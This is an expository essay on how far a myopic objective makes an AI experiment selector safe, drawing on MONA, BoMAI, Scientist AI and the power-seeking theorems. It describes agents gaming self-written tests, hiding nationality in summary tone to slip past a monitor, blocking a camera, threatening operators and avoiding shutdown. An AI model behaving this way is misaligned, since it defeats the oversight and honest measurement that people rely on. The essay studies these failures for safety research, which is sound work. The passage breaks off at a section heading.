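# What a myopic objective removes from a one-step experiment selector, and what it leaves

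## The one-step experiment selector and the argument about it

A one-step experiment selector is a computer system that picks the next experiment in a line of research. It predicts what each candidate experiment would show, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Someone runs that experiment and records the result, and the system repeats the process with the new result included. Statisticians call this method Bayesian experimental design. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering.

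AI safety researchers also care about the one-step selector, because they worry largely about AI agents that pursue goals over long periods. Staying switched on, gathering resources and misleading overseers would help with almost any long-term goal, and a system that scores only the next experiment gets no credit for any of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, include a short planning horizon among the ways to keep an AI system from making dangerous plans. A further argument is that this protection is real but limited, because a short horizon does not weaken the search that picks the experiment, and that search is enough to cause some catastrophes.

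### From forecasts to a choice

The selector is built from a predictor, a model that takes in a question and returns a probability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the question is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the answer is 0.05. (LawZero is a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.) The predictor doesn't recommend anything or act on its answer.

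A few lines of code turn such a predictor into a selector. Let $x$ stand for a design, meaning whatever the system can choose: an experiment, a protocol, a molecule, a program. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the design space, the set of all designs the system could return, and let $h$ be the record of earlier designs and their results. For each design, the code gets from the predictor the probability of every possible result $y$, given the record. It then multiplies each probability by the usefulness $u$ of that result and adds up:

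$$s(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x, h)\; u(x, y, h)$$

This sum is the design's score. Last comes the argmax, the operation that returns the highest-scoring member of a set:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} s(x)$$

Someone builds or runs $x^*$, and the result goes into $h$, completing one round. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a round corresponds to a single step, and a whole sequence of steps is an episode. The predictor contributes only probabilities, and any preference among designs comes from $u$ and the argmax, both of which a programmer wrote.

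For example, a laboratory might want a version of an enzyme that keeps working when it gets hot. It lets 20 positions in the protein vary, with any of the 20 standard amino acids at each, which gives $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, designs. The predictor forecasts how active a variant will be after heating, the score is the expected activity, and the selector returns one variant for the laboratory to make. Scoring every variant at a billion a second would take more than three billion years, so selectors for spaces of this size approximate the argmax with a search procedure or train a second model to generate high-scoring designs directly.

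### Expected information gain

A laboratory that wants to learn why the enzyme fails, and not yet to fix it, needs a score that measures learning. The usual choice is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the competing theories that an experiment should bring. With $\theta$ for the unknown true theory, the definition in Rainforth and colleagues, with the record $h$ written in, is

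$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[p(\theta \mid h)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x, h)}\big[H[p(\theta \mid h, x, y)]\big]$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the current uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty remaining after the experiment, averaged over its possible results.

Suppose the laboratory has two equally likely theories about why an enzyme fails in the heat: either a loose loop near the active site unfolds, or the protein's core does. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. The laboratory could make a variant with a stiffened loop and heat it, a test that points to the true theory 90% of the time, whichever theory that is. After either result, one theory would have a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The remaining entropy would be $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so the test has an expected information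 gain of $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. The expected gain would be 0.03 bits for a test that was right 60% of the time and 0.92 bits for one that was right 99% of the time, so the argmax over all three is the 99% test. Expected gain also depends on earlier results. If the laboratory runs the 90% test once, an independent repeat in the next round has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because one theory already has a probability of 0.9.

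All these figures come from the predictor's own probabilities. If the stiffened-loop test is right only 60% of the time but the predictor's probability for this is 90%, the score overstates the experiment's worth by half a bit. The score error is the difference between a design's score and the value its users wanted the score to measure. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data.

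### The pipeline in the Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues describe how to build such a selector on top of a predictor that they intend to be safe. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, explains data and answers questions and has no goals of its own. In the research process they describe, the system holds a probability distribution over theories and uses it to generate informative experiments, which humans run or simulate. The new data update the distribution, and the cycle repeats.

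Since nobody can list all possible experiments, the proposal trains a neural network, the experiment generator, to produce good ones. Training goes as follows.

1. The current generator, in an exploratory mode, proposes a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI draws a theory that bears on the experiment, with likelier theories coming up more often.
3. On the assumption that this theory is true and that someone runs the experiment, it draws an outcome.
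4. It divides the probability of that outcome under the drawn theory by its average probability over all theories, and takes the logarithm.
5. A separate network, the information gain estimator, learns to predict this logarithm from the description of the experiment alone.
6. The estimator's output then serves as the reward for training the generator.

The logarithm in step 4 is a useful training target because its average is the expected information gain. In the enzyme example, each outcome of the stiffened-loop test has an average probability of 0.5. Nine times in ten the outcome agrees with the drawn theory, and the logarithm is $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$. One time in ten it disagrees, and the logarithm is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$. The average is 0.53 bits, as before. A network trained on many of these noisy values learns to predict their average, so it can score an experiment without simulating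 every combination of theory and outcome.

The proposal trains the generator with GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which make the probability of producing an experiment rise with the experiment's information gain. Unlike a strict argmax, which would always select the most informative experiment, the generator will sometimes produce a mediocre one. How far this limits the search depends on how steeply the probability rises.

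Two precautions apply to the generator. First, the Scientist AI also acts as a guardrail, estimating the chance that a proposed experiment would do harm and blocking those above a threshold. Second, Bengio and colleagues warn of designs that would tamper with the sources of information gain, raising the reward without anyone learning anything. They would rule such designs out of scope and treat the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about. They expect the search for a high reward to cause this problem even though the reward in step 6 covers a single experiment and includes nothing about the future.

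### Two selectors from 2026

Two research groups have since built selectors that do maximise expected information gain. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) first built the predictor, which they call Ibis0. They trained an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on biological hypotheses from three kinds of data (drug effects on cancer cells, gene-knockout screens and human genetic associations) until its stated probabilities roughly matched how often the hypotheses held.

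The selection test used 512 fresh cases in each of the three fields. Each case has one hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line, and 16 related experiments whose results are hidden. The selector scores all 16. For each experiment, a second trained model generates one possible result that would support the claim the experiment tests and one that would not. Ibis0 estimates how likely each result is and how uncertain the main hypothesis would remain after it. The selector reveals the actual result of the highest-scoring experiment and repeats the procedure on the rest.

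The first experiment chosen this way removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average. A variant that drew its outcomes from the training data, without a simulator, removed 0.131, and a random choice removed 0.023. Language models prompted to name the best experiment, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Ibis0 itself, removed at most 0.062. Ibis0's good probabilities helped it pick experiments only when it was wrapped in code that scored every candidate and took the maximum. The advantage came from this search, which covered only 16 candidates.

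The size of the selector's advantage needs careful interpretation because Igoe and colleagues measured information with a version of Ibis0, which belongs to the same family as the model that supplied the scores. Judged by how quickly belief in the correct answer rose, the selector needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but only slightly outperformed a prompted Opus 5. On the drug data, the selector and Opus 5 also tied for information gained.

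The second selector ran experiments on people. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, which keeps a registry of psychological theories written as programs. It picks the survey questions that best separate those theories, posts the survey on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, and passes the answers to language-model agents that criticise the theories and write new ones. In one of its three domains, each participant saw 64 pairs of coin-flip sequences and said which sequence in each pair looked more random. A design in this domain is the whole set of 64 pairs, and there are far too many possible sets to score one by one.

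Auto-Psych avoids this problem with an algorithm called GreedyEIG. It starts with an empty set and estimates how much each available question would add to the set's expected information gain, using 1,000 simulated scenarios in the coin-flip domain. It adds the question with the largest estimated gain, then recalculates for the next place. Once the largest estimated gain is within two standard errors of zero, it fills the remaining places with the questions for which a single response would be most informative.

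In nine coin-flip experiments, 359 people made 23,104 judgments. All three runs of the system ended with a theory that fitted the data much better than the four published theories it had started from. In a second domain, where people guess which picture a speaker means, the team ran a preregistered follow-up with 1,108 participants and 312 displays. They chose half of the displays by GreedyEIG-style scoring and the other half at random. The best new theory beat the strongest starting theory by 142 points of log predictive density (a measure of how well a theory predicts answers) on the selected half and by 56 on the random half. This difference would be expected if selection finds questions on which the theories disagree. However, another run's theory did about equally well on both halves. Prystawski and colleagues also cite simulations in which random designs sometimes led to better estimates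 than designs that maximally separate the theories, so maximising this score does not always maximise learning.

### What "myopic" means

Both selectors have a myopic objective, one that counts only the current round's score and gives later rounds zero weight. Reinforcement learning expresses such weights with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In round $t$, a system that cares about the future maximises the expected value of

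$$s_t + \gamma s_{t+1} + \gamma^2 s_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of score ten rounds away counts for 0.35 of a point now. With $\gamma = 0$, scores after $s_t$ count for nothing. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay from the AI safety community, calls agents of this kind "time-limited myopic". (The essay describes this as a discount *rate* of zero, which to an economist would mean full weight on the future.) Its example is an AI system that imitates people. Such a system would never imitate badly now to make imitation easier later, for example by giving someone a simple plan because a simple plan is easy to copy.

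The imitator lacks a cross-round incentive, meaning a reason to accept a lower score now, or to choose a particular design now, because doing so raises scores in later rounds. A simulation in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) gives an example. A vehicle has two chances to measure a drifting plume of contaminant and find its source, and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the distance it moves. Wind will carry the plume to the right before the second measurement. The one-step method moves the vehicle left, where the first reading is most informative, and then has to move it back to the right to follow the plume. A planner that accounts for both rounds generally moves it right from the start. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the planner earned an average reward of 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the one-step method.

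Statisticians call the one-step method greedy. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on adaptive design, treats "greedy" and "myopic" as synonyms and explains that the method chooses each design as though no other would follow. A myopic objective produces the same behaviour, but for a different purpose. Statisticians want the most information from the whole sequence and accept one-step scoring because it takes less computation, so they count the plume result as a defect to repair. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) repairs it by training a network to maximise the information gained over an entire sequence of experiments. A safety researcher omits the term for later experiments on purpose, and this kind of repair would put it back. Auto-Psych's GreedyEIG is greedy in another sense, because it chooses the questions for a single experiment one at a time. An algorithm could also do that for an objective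 that covered a hundred rounds.

In myopic training, the training signal rewards each step for that step alone. David Lindner described a recent example, a method called MONA, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025). At each step, the system gets a reward for any immediate result and another for how sensible the step looks to humans in the long run. The system has no incentive to set up its own later rewards, though the people who approve its steps may be thinking years ahead. A finished model reasons myopically if later consequences play no part in how it arrives at an output. Myopic training makes such reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a selector's last step is an explicit argmax, its objective is written out in code, so the doubt is about whether the underlying predictor reasons myopically.

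Myopia is different from a lack of memory, though people also confuse the two. A myopic system doesn't plan for future rounds, but it can remember past ones. The Ibis0 selector, for example, is myopic even though it carries its results forward from round to round. The Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues keeps nothing from one query to the next, so identical queries get identical answers. But a program with no memory could still return the first move of the best ten-round plan each time someone called it.

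### Consequence invariance

*The Scientist AI*, a 2026 paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, makes one of these properties a requirement. It states that "the training signal must be myopic", meaning that the signal may reflect only how accurate a prediction is for the given query and data. The paper calls this requirement consequence invariance. If training does not depend on what happens in the world after a prediction, it cannot teach the predictor to bias its answers towards outcomes it would favour.

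*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. The predictor's training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and on prior probabilities set beforehand. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the model by how well each did after release, because that would also select for effects on the world. The predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

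Consequence invariance is stricter than a discount factor of zero. A myopic objective ignores consequences in later rounds, while consequence invariance keeps all effects of the predictor's answers out of its training, however soon they arrive. A selector cannot follow an equally strict rule in its own choices, because it picks designs based on their expected effects.

The requirement therefore covers the predictor but not what someone builds on it. Bengio and colleagues place the safety of agentic scaffolds (code that uses the predictor to pursue some aim) outside the scope of their 2026 paper, and they say their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agent. LawZero wants any agency to sit in explicit code that people can audit. A footnote by Fornasiere and colleagues illustrates the boundary. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system averages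 over both and does not look for an experiment to decide between them, whereas a selector's only job is to look for that experiment.

### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. A myopic objective contains no term for later rounds.
2. It therefore gives the selector no cross-round incentive, and so no reason to preserve itself, gather resources or deceive anyone for the sake of later scores.
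3. Search pressure, meaning how strongly selection favours high-scoring designs over typical ones, depends on the design space and on how hard the selector maximises the score. It does not depend on how many rounds the objective covers.
4. Some catastrophes need only strong search within a single round, with no incentive that reaches beyond it.

The conclusion is that a myopic objective blocks some routes to catastrophe and leaves others open.

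By definition, the objective has no term for later rounds. The inference from this to the selector's incentives could be wrong, because it assumes that the system actually maximises the written objective and that the current score includes nothing about later rounds. The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on this inference.

The claim about search pressure is easiest to see with the enzyme. In every round the selector picks from the same $10^{26}$ variants, whether the laboratory plans one round or a hundred. Changing $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0 alters which variant counts as best, but it does not shrink the list or weaken the maximisation.

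Most of the disagreement will probably be about the claim that search within one round can be enough. In their case for the predictor, Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful outcome that takes precise coordination to a needle in a haystack, which a process can find reliably only with some signal that it is getting closer. Their training withholds that signal. A selector adds one, because every design in the space has a score and the argmax picks the design with the highest score. This signal favours high scores whether or not the designs are harmful, so the danger depends on how often the designs at the very top of the ranking are also harmful.

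## What a myopic objective removes: incentives that run across rounds

A choice between two designs is enough to show where a cross-round incentive comes from. Suppose the enzyme laboratory has sixteen equally likely theories of why its protein fails in the heat, which amounts to 4 bits of uncertainty, and two rounds in which to narrow them down. Design X is an ordinary assay that yields 1.0 bit now and leaves another 1.0 bit for the next round. Design Y yields only 0.6 bits, but it also secures a better instrument, and the instrument makes the next round worth 3.0 bits. A selector with discount factor $\gamma$ compares

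$$1.0 + 1.0\gamma \quad\text{with}\quad 0.6 + 3.0\gamma$$

Y has the higher total when $2\gamma > 0.4$, which means at any discount factor above 0.2. At 0.9, the totals are 1.9 for X and 3.3 for Y. At zero, the selector compares only the first-round values, 1.0 and 0.6, and returns X, although over the two rounds Y would give the laboratory 3.6 bits and X only 2.0.

In general, giving up $c$ bits now to gain $g$ bits $k$ rounds later raises the discounted total when $\gamma^k g > c$. Gathering resources and staying in service are both examples. Suppose the laboratory will retire the selector after this round unless the results impress the funders. A showy design scores 0.4 bits less than the best one but keeps the selector running, and the selector then gains 1.0 bit in every later round. The discounted value of those later rounds is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ bits, which exceeds 0.4 when $\gamma$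 is above about 0.29.

Winning trust by deception is worthwhile only at a higher discount factor. Suppose reviewers veto designs they cannot follow. If the selector proposed unusually simple designs for five rounds, each yielding 0.2 bits less than the best available, the reviewers would stop checking, and every later round would yield an extra 0.5 bits. This plan raises the discounted total when $0.5\gamma^5 > 0.2(1-\gamma^5)$, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.78.

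A discount factor of 0.1 would rule out all three plans, but not a plan with a large enough payoff, because for any positive $\gamma$ some gain $g$ satisfies $\gamma^k g > c$. The left side is zero for every future gain only when $\gamma = 0$.

### Control incentives

These examples cover three plans that somebody thought of. Covering other plans requires a test that applies to any variable a system might influence, such as the one in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). The paper represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects. One node is the decision, some are utilities (the quantities the system maximises), and the rest are facts about the world.

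They define an instrumental control incentive on a variable $Z$ by asking whether the decision's effect on $Z$ matters to the utility, separately from everything else the decision does. Let $U$ be total utility, and let $U_{Z_d}$ be the utility that would result if $Z$ took the value it has under some alternative decision $d$ while the actual decision determined everything else. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

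$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_d} \mid k] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid k]$$

where $k$ is what the system knows when it decides.

Let $Z$ be whether the enzyme laboratory has the better instrument, and assume that without it the round after Y would be worth 1.0 bit. At $\gamma = 0.9$, Y is optimal, with a total of 3.3. If the laboratory ran Y but had the equipment it would have had under X, the total would be $0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5$. These totals differ, so the selector has a control incentive on the instrument. At $\gamma = 0$, X is optimal and the utility is 1.0 with or without the instrument, so the selector has no such incentive.

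Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the graph, which avoids doing this calculation for every variable. A diagram admits a control incentive on $Z$ if and only if some directed path runs from the decision through $Z$ to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $Z$ or $Z$ cannot affect the utility, so the two sides of the definition are equal and there is no incentive. If there is a path, some problem with this graph has a control incentive on $Z$, but a particular problem may not.

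The test also excludes things that would be useful but that the system cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess opponent resigning immediately. A chess program would gain from the resignation, but it has no control incentive on it if no move can bring it about.

Both papers apply the criterion to a system that picks social media posts to maximise clicks. Posts influence a user's opinions, which influence clicks. Because of this path through opinions, the system may gain by making the user more emotional and so easier to predict. The suggested repair is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts still change the user's opinions after this repair, but there is no longer an arrow from the changed opinions to the utility. Setting $\gamma$ to zero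 removes the same kind of link. Y still secures the instrument, but nothing the instrument does later counts towards the objective.

### The theorem behind MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, apply this criterion to reinforcement learning. The method is the one that Lindner, a member of the team, described on AXRP. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains an agent to choose each action $a_i$ by

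$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I_i(a) + r^A_i(a) \,\big]$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's long-run approval.

Their Theorem 3.1 compares the agent's incentives with those under ordinary reinforcement learning. In their diagram, action $a_i$ affects state $s_i$, which affects the next state and so on to the end of the episode, and each state determines a reward. An ordinary agent maximises all the rewards. The path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ passes through every later state, so the agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. The MONA agent at step $i$ maximises only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Its action still changes later states, but no arrow leads from them to anything it maximises, so it has control incentives only on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$.

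The theorem supports the inference that an agent with a myopic objective has no cross-round incentives, but it also lists what the agent still has reason to influence, including approval. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent can gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. A selector whose score includes a reviewer's rating would likewise have a reason to mislead the reviewer into thinking the present design is better than it is, if doing so raises the present score. It would have no reason to build up the reviewer's trust for later rounds.

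Training across many rounds can still restore hidden incentives, as work on meta-learning has found. The theorem also does not apply if the current reward depends on later outcomes.

### Three tests of the theorem

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps. In each comparison, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same rewards, but MONA credited each step only with its own reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning also credited early steps with rewards that arrived later.

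In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned a reward equal to the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. There were 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because Gemini could already solve such problems, it was prompted to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

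After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. Asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The tests were correct, and the code passed them all. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list, since it gained nothing by writing easy tests when the reward for passing them came a step later. Across ten training runs, the ordinary agents earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on independent, high-quality tests.

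The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, with a monitor penalising any reference to nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of +1 for matching that decision and −1 for not matching it, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

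The MONA agents reached roughly that ceiling over five runs, and the ordinary agents exceeded it. Monitor penalties were below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1 for both, so the ordinary agents were conveying nationality without mentioning it. They did this through tone. For example, when two applications from a teacher differed only in nationality, the summaries described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. When the team swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply and the MONA agents' did not change.

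Some of this cheating needed less coordination than the definition suggests. The team gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and found that, early in training, their tone swayed the copy almost as much as it swayed the agent. The agent developed a code that it read better than the copy did only later in training. MONA prevented both because the summary step received no credit for the decision.

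The third experiment took place on a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent was meant to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. In this experiment, the team could vary the planning horizon directly. With a horizon of one step and approval based on the intended behaviour, the agent pushed in one box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because a one-step agent far from the hole gets no reward for moving closer.

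A MONA agent might avoid cheating only because it never discovers the trick while exploring, rather than because it lacks the incentive. To separate these explanations, the team ran another experiment that started training from a neural network that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the network stopped blocking the camera in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

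*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a later reproduction, gives the numbers for the neural-network version. In the DeepMind team's released results, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath re-ran the simpler tabular version but took these figures from the released files, so they confirm the published contrast but do not come from a new run of the full training.

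Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned from data. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe.

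All of these environments are small, two of them only two steps long, and the designers planted a cheat in each. DeepMind's team also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but the agents never settled into collusion under either method, so the comparison was inconclusive. There is good evidence that removing credit for later rewards removes behaviour that depends on that credit, but little evidence about how often such behaviour would arise in a realistic system.

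### Approval that depends on outcomes

In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval differently. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Multi-step reward hacking returned, even though the optimisation was as myopic as before. The agent quickly learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to the tone.

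The diagram shows why. The approval at step one now depended on what happened at step two, so a path ran from the summary through the decision to the approval. In the original set-up, the approval depended only on how the summary looked to the grader. In the extreme case, an overseer could play out the whole episode in the real environment and give its total reward as approval, which would make MONA identical to ordinary reinforcement learning.

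Whether an experiment selector's objective is myopic depends on what the current score measures as well as on the weight $\gamma$ given to later scores. A programmer could set $\gamma$ to zero and still write a usefulness function $u$ that rewards a result for how much it will help the next ten experiments. In the two-round example, adding the instrument's expected benefit to Y's current score gives $0.6 + 3.0 = 3.6$ against 2.0 for X, so the selector chooses Y even though $\gamma$ is zero.

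### BoMAI and the sealed room

A short horizon also protects less if an action's effects on the outside world can feed back to the system before the horizon ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, address this by adding a physical barrier. Their theoretical design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), maximises reward over one episode of many steps, so an episode corresponds to one of the selector's rounds. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

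Suppose BoMAI had a plan to gain power in the outside world. It could carry out the plan only through the operator, who cannot act on it before leaving the room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so the plan cannot increase the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

The horizon determines which rewards count, but what can affect those rewards during an episode depends on the room. If the room were replaced with an internet connection, a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with its own reward within a single episode, even if it had no interest in later ones. An experiment selector has no such room, because running a design means acting on the world. If a design takes three months to run, the round lasts three months, and anything the design sets off in that time can affect the result, even with a discount factor of zero.

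Even with the room, Cohen and colleagues found a gap in the argument. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and its rewards are stored in computer memory. One world-model could represent the reward as the number the operator typed, and another as whatever the memory cell eventually holds, which someone outside might alter after the episode. The two models make identical predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so the agent cannot tell from experience which is correct. An agent that believed the second would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram do not guarantee nice behaviour, because the agent acts on its own model of the world, which may contain arrows that the real diagram lacks.

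Their answer is to penalise memory use. BoMAI gives each world-model a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the amount of memory that the model needs to predict events during an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. They call a world-model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. The safety theorem is

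$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's leading world-model is benign}\big] = 1$$

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that BoMAI initially assigns positive probability to the true description of its environment and to the true behaviour of a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions during learning. The second is that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support the memory assumption with data from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better agents used more memory in larger environments. This is some evidence for the general idea, but it is far from enough to establish the assumption, which covers every accurate model.

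A companion theorem shows that BoMAI's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. The safety result also takes hold only eventually, with no date given, and BoMAI needs far too much computation to run because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The safety result doesn't rule out deception within an episode either. BoMAI has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, and a correct one only as far as the operator can tell the difference. The authors consider this failure safe enough to fix by trial and error. If the answer is a design that someone will build outside the room, that judgement holds only if people find the fault before it does serious harm.

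### Power and the weight of the future

BoMAI is meant as an exception to a general tendency, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals will seek power because power helps with most of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into mathematics. They define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of how well an agent could do from there:

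$$\mathrm{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best discounted total that the agent can achieve from $s$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$ and rescales the rest. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions provably make it optimal to keep options open. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, most also make it optimal to head for larger sets of final states. Shutdown usually leads to a single final state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

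The original proof showed that, in a small environment, at least half of the variants of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this minimum to three-quarters. These results describe optimal behaviour, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour.

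Not all of these theorems need a heavily weighted future. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one under which states with more options have at least as much power for most reward functions, at any discount factor from 0 up to 1. A worked case shows how this fits with the claim that myopia removes the incentive.

Say that an agent can shut down, and receive the reward of the shutdown state for ever, or stay on. If it stays on, it passes through one intermediate state and then settles in the best of $n$ final states. Draw every state's reward independently and evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that staying on is optimal works out as

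$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 final states, the probability that going to the intermediate state is optimal is 94% at a discount factor of 0.9, 60% at 0.2 and 50% at zero. The intermediate state has a power of 0.99 at every discount factor, and the shutdown state has a power of 0.5. The intermediate state is therefore still powerful when $\gamma$ is zero, but the agent no longer has a reason to go there, because the rewards from the options it offers come a step too late to count. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about their own example, where neither branch is more likely to be optimal if the discount factor is zero and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

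### Indifference and aversion

With a discount factor of zero, though, half of the agents in this example still stay on, because the intermediate state happens to give them more reward than shutdown. The myopic objective removes the incentive to seek power without adding any other incentive.

The two-round example shows the same limit. If Y yielded 1.01 bits now instead of 0.6, the myopic selector would return Y for the extra 0.01 bits, and the laboratory would still acquire the instrument. The selector would also return Y if Y secured a hundred instruments or control of the building, since neither appears in the score. Everitt and colleagues' definition allows every optimal policy to affect a variable in a particular way as a side effect, without any control incentive on it.

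Farquhar and colleagues accept that a myopic agent can take the first step of a long-term cheat by luck, if that step also scores well immediately. They construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the maximum total of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91. They think it highly unlikely that a myopic agent would find and exploit a real long-term cheat this way. That seems reasonable for elaborate plans, where each step would have to score well on its own.

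A myopic objective is less reassuring when it comes to resources. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Better instruments, bigger samples and wider data access tend to make the present experiment more informative, and they often remain after the round ends. A selector that optimizes only for this round's information could therefore gather them round after round as a by-product.

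Cohen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which BoMAI could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. It would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards, because its objective gives no weight to the outside world. They doubt the threat would be credible, since the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

Indifference to power still has a practical advantage over an active interest in it, because a small penalty can change the selector's choice. Suppose the laboratory deducts a fixed penalty from the score of any design that acquires equipment. With Y at 1.01 bits, a penalty of 0.02 bits is enough to make the myopic selector switch back to X. At a discount factor of 0.9, Y scores 3.71 bits and X scores 1.9, so the penalty would have to exceed 1.81 bits.

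## When incentives across rounds come back

The theorem behind MONA describes an agent whose behaviour depends only on its written objective. But a laboratory also chooses which selectors to keep, and it may judge them on a year of results even if each selector's objective covers only one round. Choosing selectors this way can bring back behaviour that lowers the score in the current round to raise it in later ones.

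### Selection on long-run results

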